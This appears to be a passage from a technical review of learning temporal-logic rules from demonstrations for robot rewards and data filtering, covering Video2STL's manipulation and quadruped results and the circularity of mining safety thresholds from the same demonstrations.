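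The robot then learns by reinforcement learning, with the formulas as rewards. Video2STL doesn't use the formulas to select demonstrations, so its results are only indirect evidence about data selection. On four simulated manipulation tasks, the robot reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of episodes and was still there at the end in 67.0%, compared with 81.5% and 59.5% using the benchmark's handmade reward.

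In the PushCube task, a robot arm pushes a cube to a target. All seven of the task's formulas passed the filter, though the appendix lists eight. Atasever and colleagues describe this step as validation rather than aggressive pruning. The test is easy to pass because the formulas' thresholds come from the same kind of runs used in the test. It can reject a formula whose events don't occur in the robot's runs or occur in a different order.

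The filter can't reject a formula for being too weak, because successful runs satisfy weak formulas too. One of the PushCube formulas requires only that the cube always stay on its support, which a robot that never moves also satisfies. The formula does penalise a robot that knocks the cube off the table, but the filter doesn't show this. Testing each formula on failed or random runs as well would show which failures it detects, as the score in ILCL does.

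The experiments with a simulated four-legged robot suggest that passing the filter says little about how useful a set of formulas is. The source was a video of a dog on a treadmill, and three different models wrote the formulas. The thresholds came largely from existing settings, so the filter had more to reject:

| Model | Formulas that passed, of those tested | Speed-tracking success of the trained robot |
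|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 4 of 10 | 100% at all speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s |
| Qwen 3.8 | 7 of 14 | 100% at all speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 m/s |
| Gemini 3.1 | 6 of 6 | 25% at 0.3 m/s, 100% from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s, 40% at 1.6 m/s, 0% from 1.9 m/s |

The model whose formulas all passed produced the worst robot, but the formulas may not be the reason, because the rest of the reward also differed. In the Gemini version, a rule the researchers added allowed a speed error of up to 0.6 m/s, whereas the success test at 1.9 m/s allows only 0.285 m/s. The filtering runs also stopped at 1.6 m/s, so the filter couldn't detect problems at higher speeds.

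A threshold error explains the worst manipulation result. In LiftPegUpright, the robot has to stand a tall, narrow peg on its end. The benchmark counts the peg as upright even if the gripper still holds it, while the formulas from the video also require the robot to let go. The threshold from the robot runs allowed a tilt of 15.9°, but the peg tips over at 11.8°, so the robot often released it too early. The peg reached the upright position in 59% of episodes but was still upright at the end in only 5%.

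This threshold is based only on successful runs, which show what tilts can occur in a success but not where failure begins. A peg tilted by 15° is fine while a gripper holds it. But if a filter used the same threshold to decide when a peg was upright, it could keep recordings in which someone released the peg at 14°, unless another part of the formula detected the fall.

### Learning a rule from the behaviour it should correct

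A formula mined from demonstrations has limited use for filtering those same demonstrations. ILCL searches for formulas that every demonstration satisfies, so filtering with one would remove nothing. If all the drivers in a data set pass cyclists at about 1 m but the law requires 1.5 m, no method can infer the legal distance from their driving.

Allowing some exceptions helps when most of the demonstrations are good. If 92 of 100 recordings keep at least 1.5 m away from the cyclist and the other eight pass at 0.8 m, a rule that all 100 satisfy cannot require more than 0.8 m. A threshold at the 10th percentile is at least 1.5 m, so it removes the eight bad recordings and possibly a few good ones. But a 10th-percentile threshold removes about 10% of any data set. If all 100 drivers pass at 0.9 to 1.1 m, it removes only the closest ten, although all 100 break the law.

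Information from another source can reduce this circularity. ILCL uses the task reward and policies trained on it, while Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstrator avoids unnecessary cost. Both approaches help to identify rules that the expert follows, but neither can recover a rule that the expert always breaks. Video2STL takes the order of events from a different demonstrator, who may be better at the task than the robot. It still takes the numbers from the robot's own runs, and in the peg task those numbers were wrong.

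The circularity matters less when the formula is used to judge the learner instead of the expert. For example, a rule mined from careful drivers who always waited for the junction to clear can be used to detect when the learner enters too early. The expert can then demonstrate what to do in that situation. The circularity may even be an advantage when modeling a student driver, because a formula mined from the student's habits can be used to check directly whether the learner shares them.

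For a robot that has to be safe, it seems reasonable to let an algorithm propose the order of events but to set the safety thresholds independently of the demonstrations. For example, the legal passing distance is in the traffic code, and the angle at which a peg tips over can be calculated from its shape and centre of mass.
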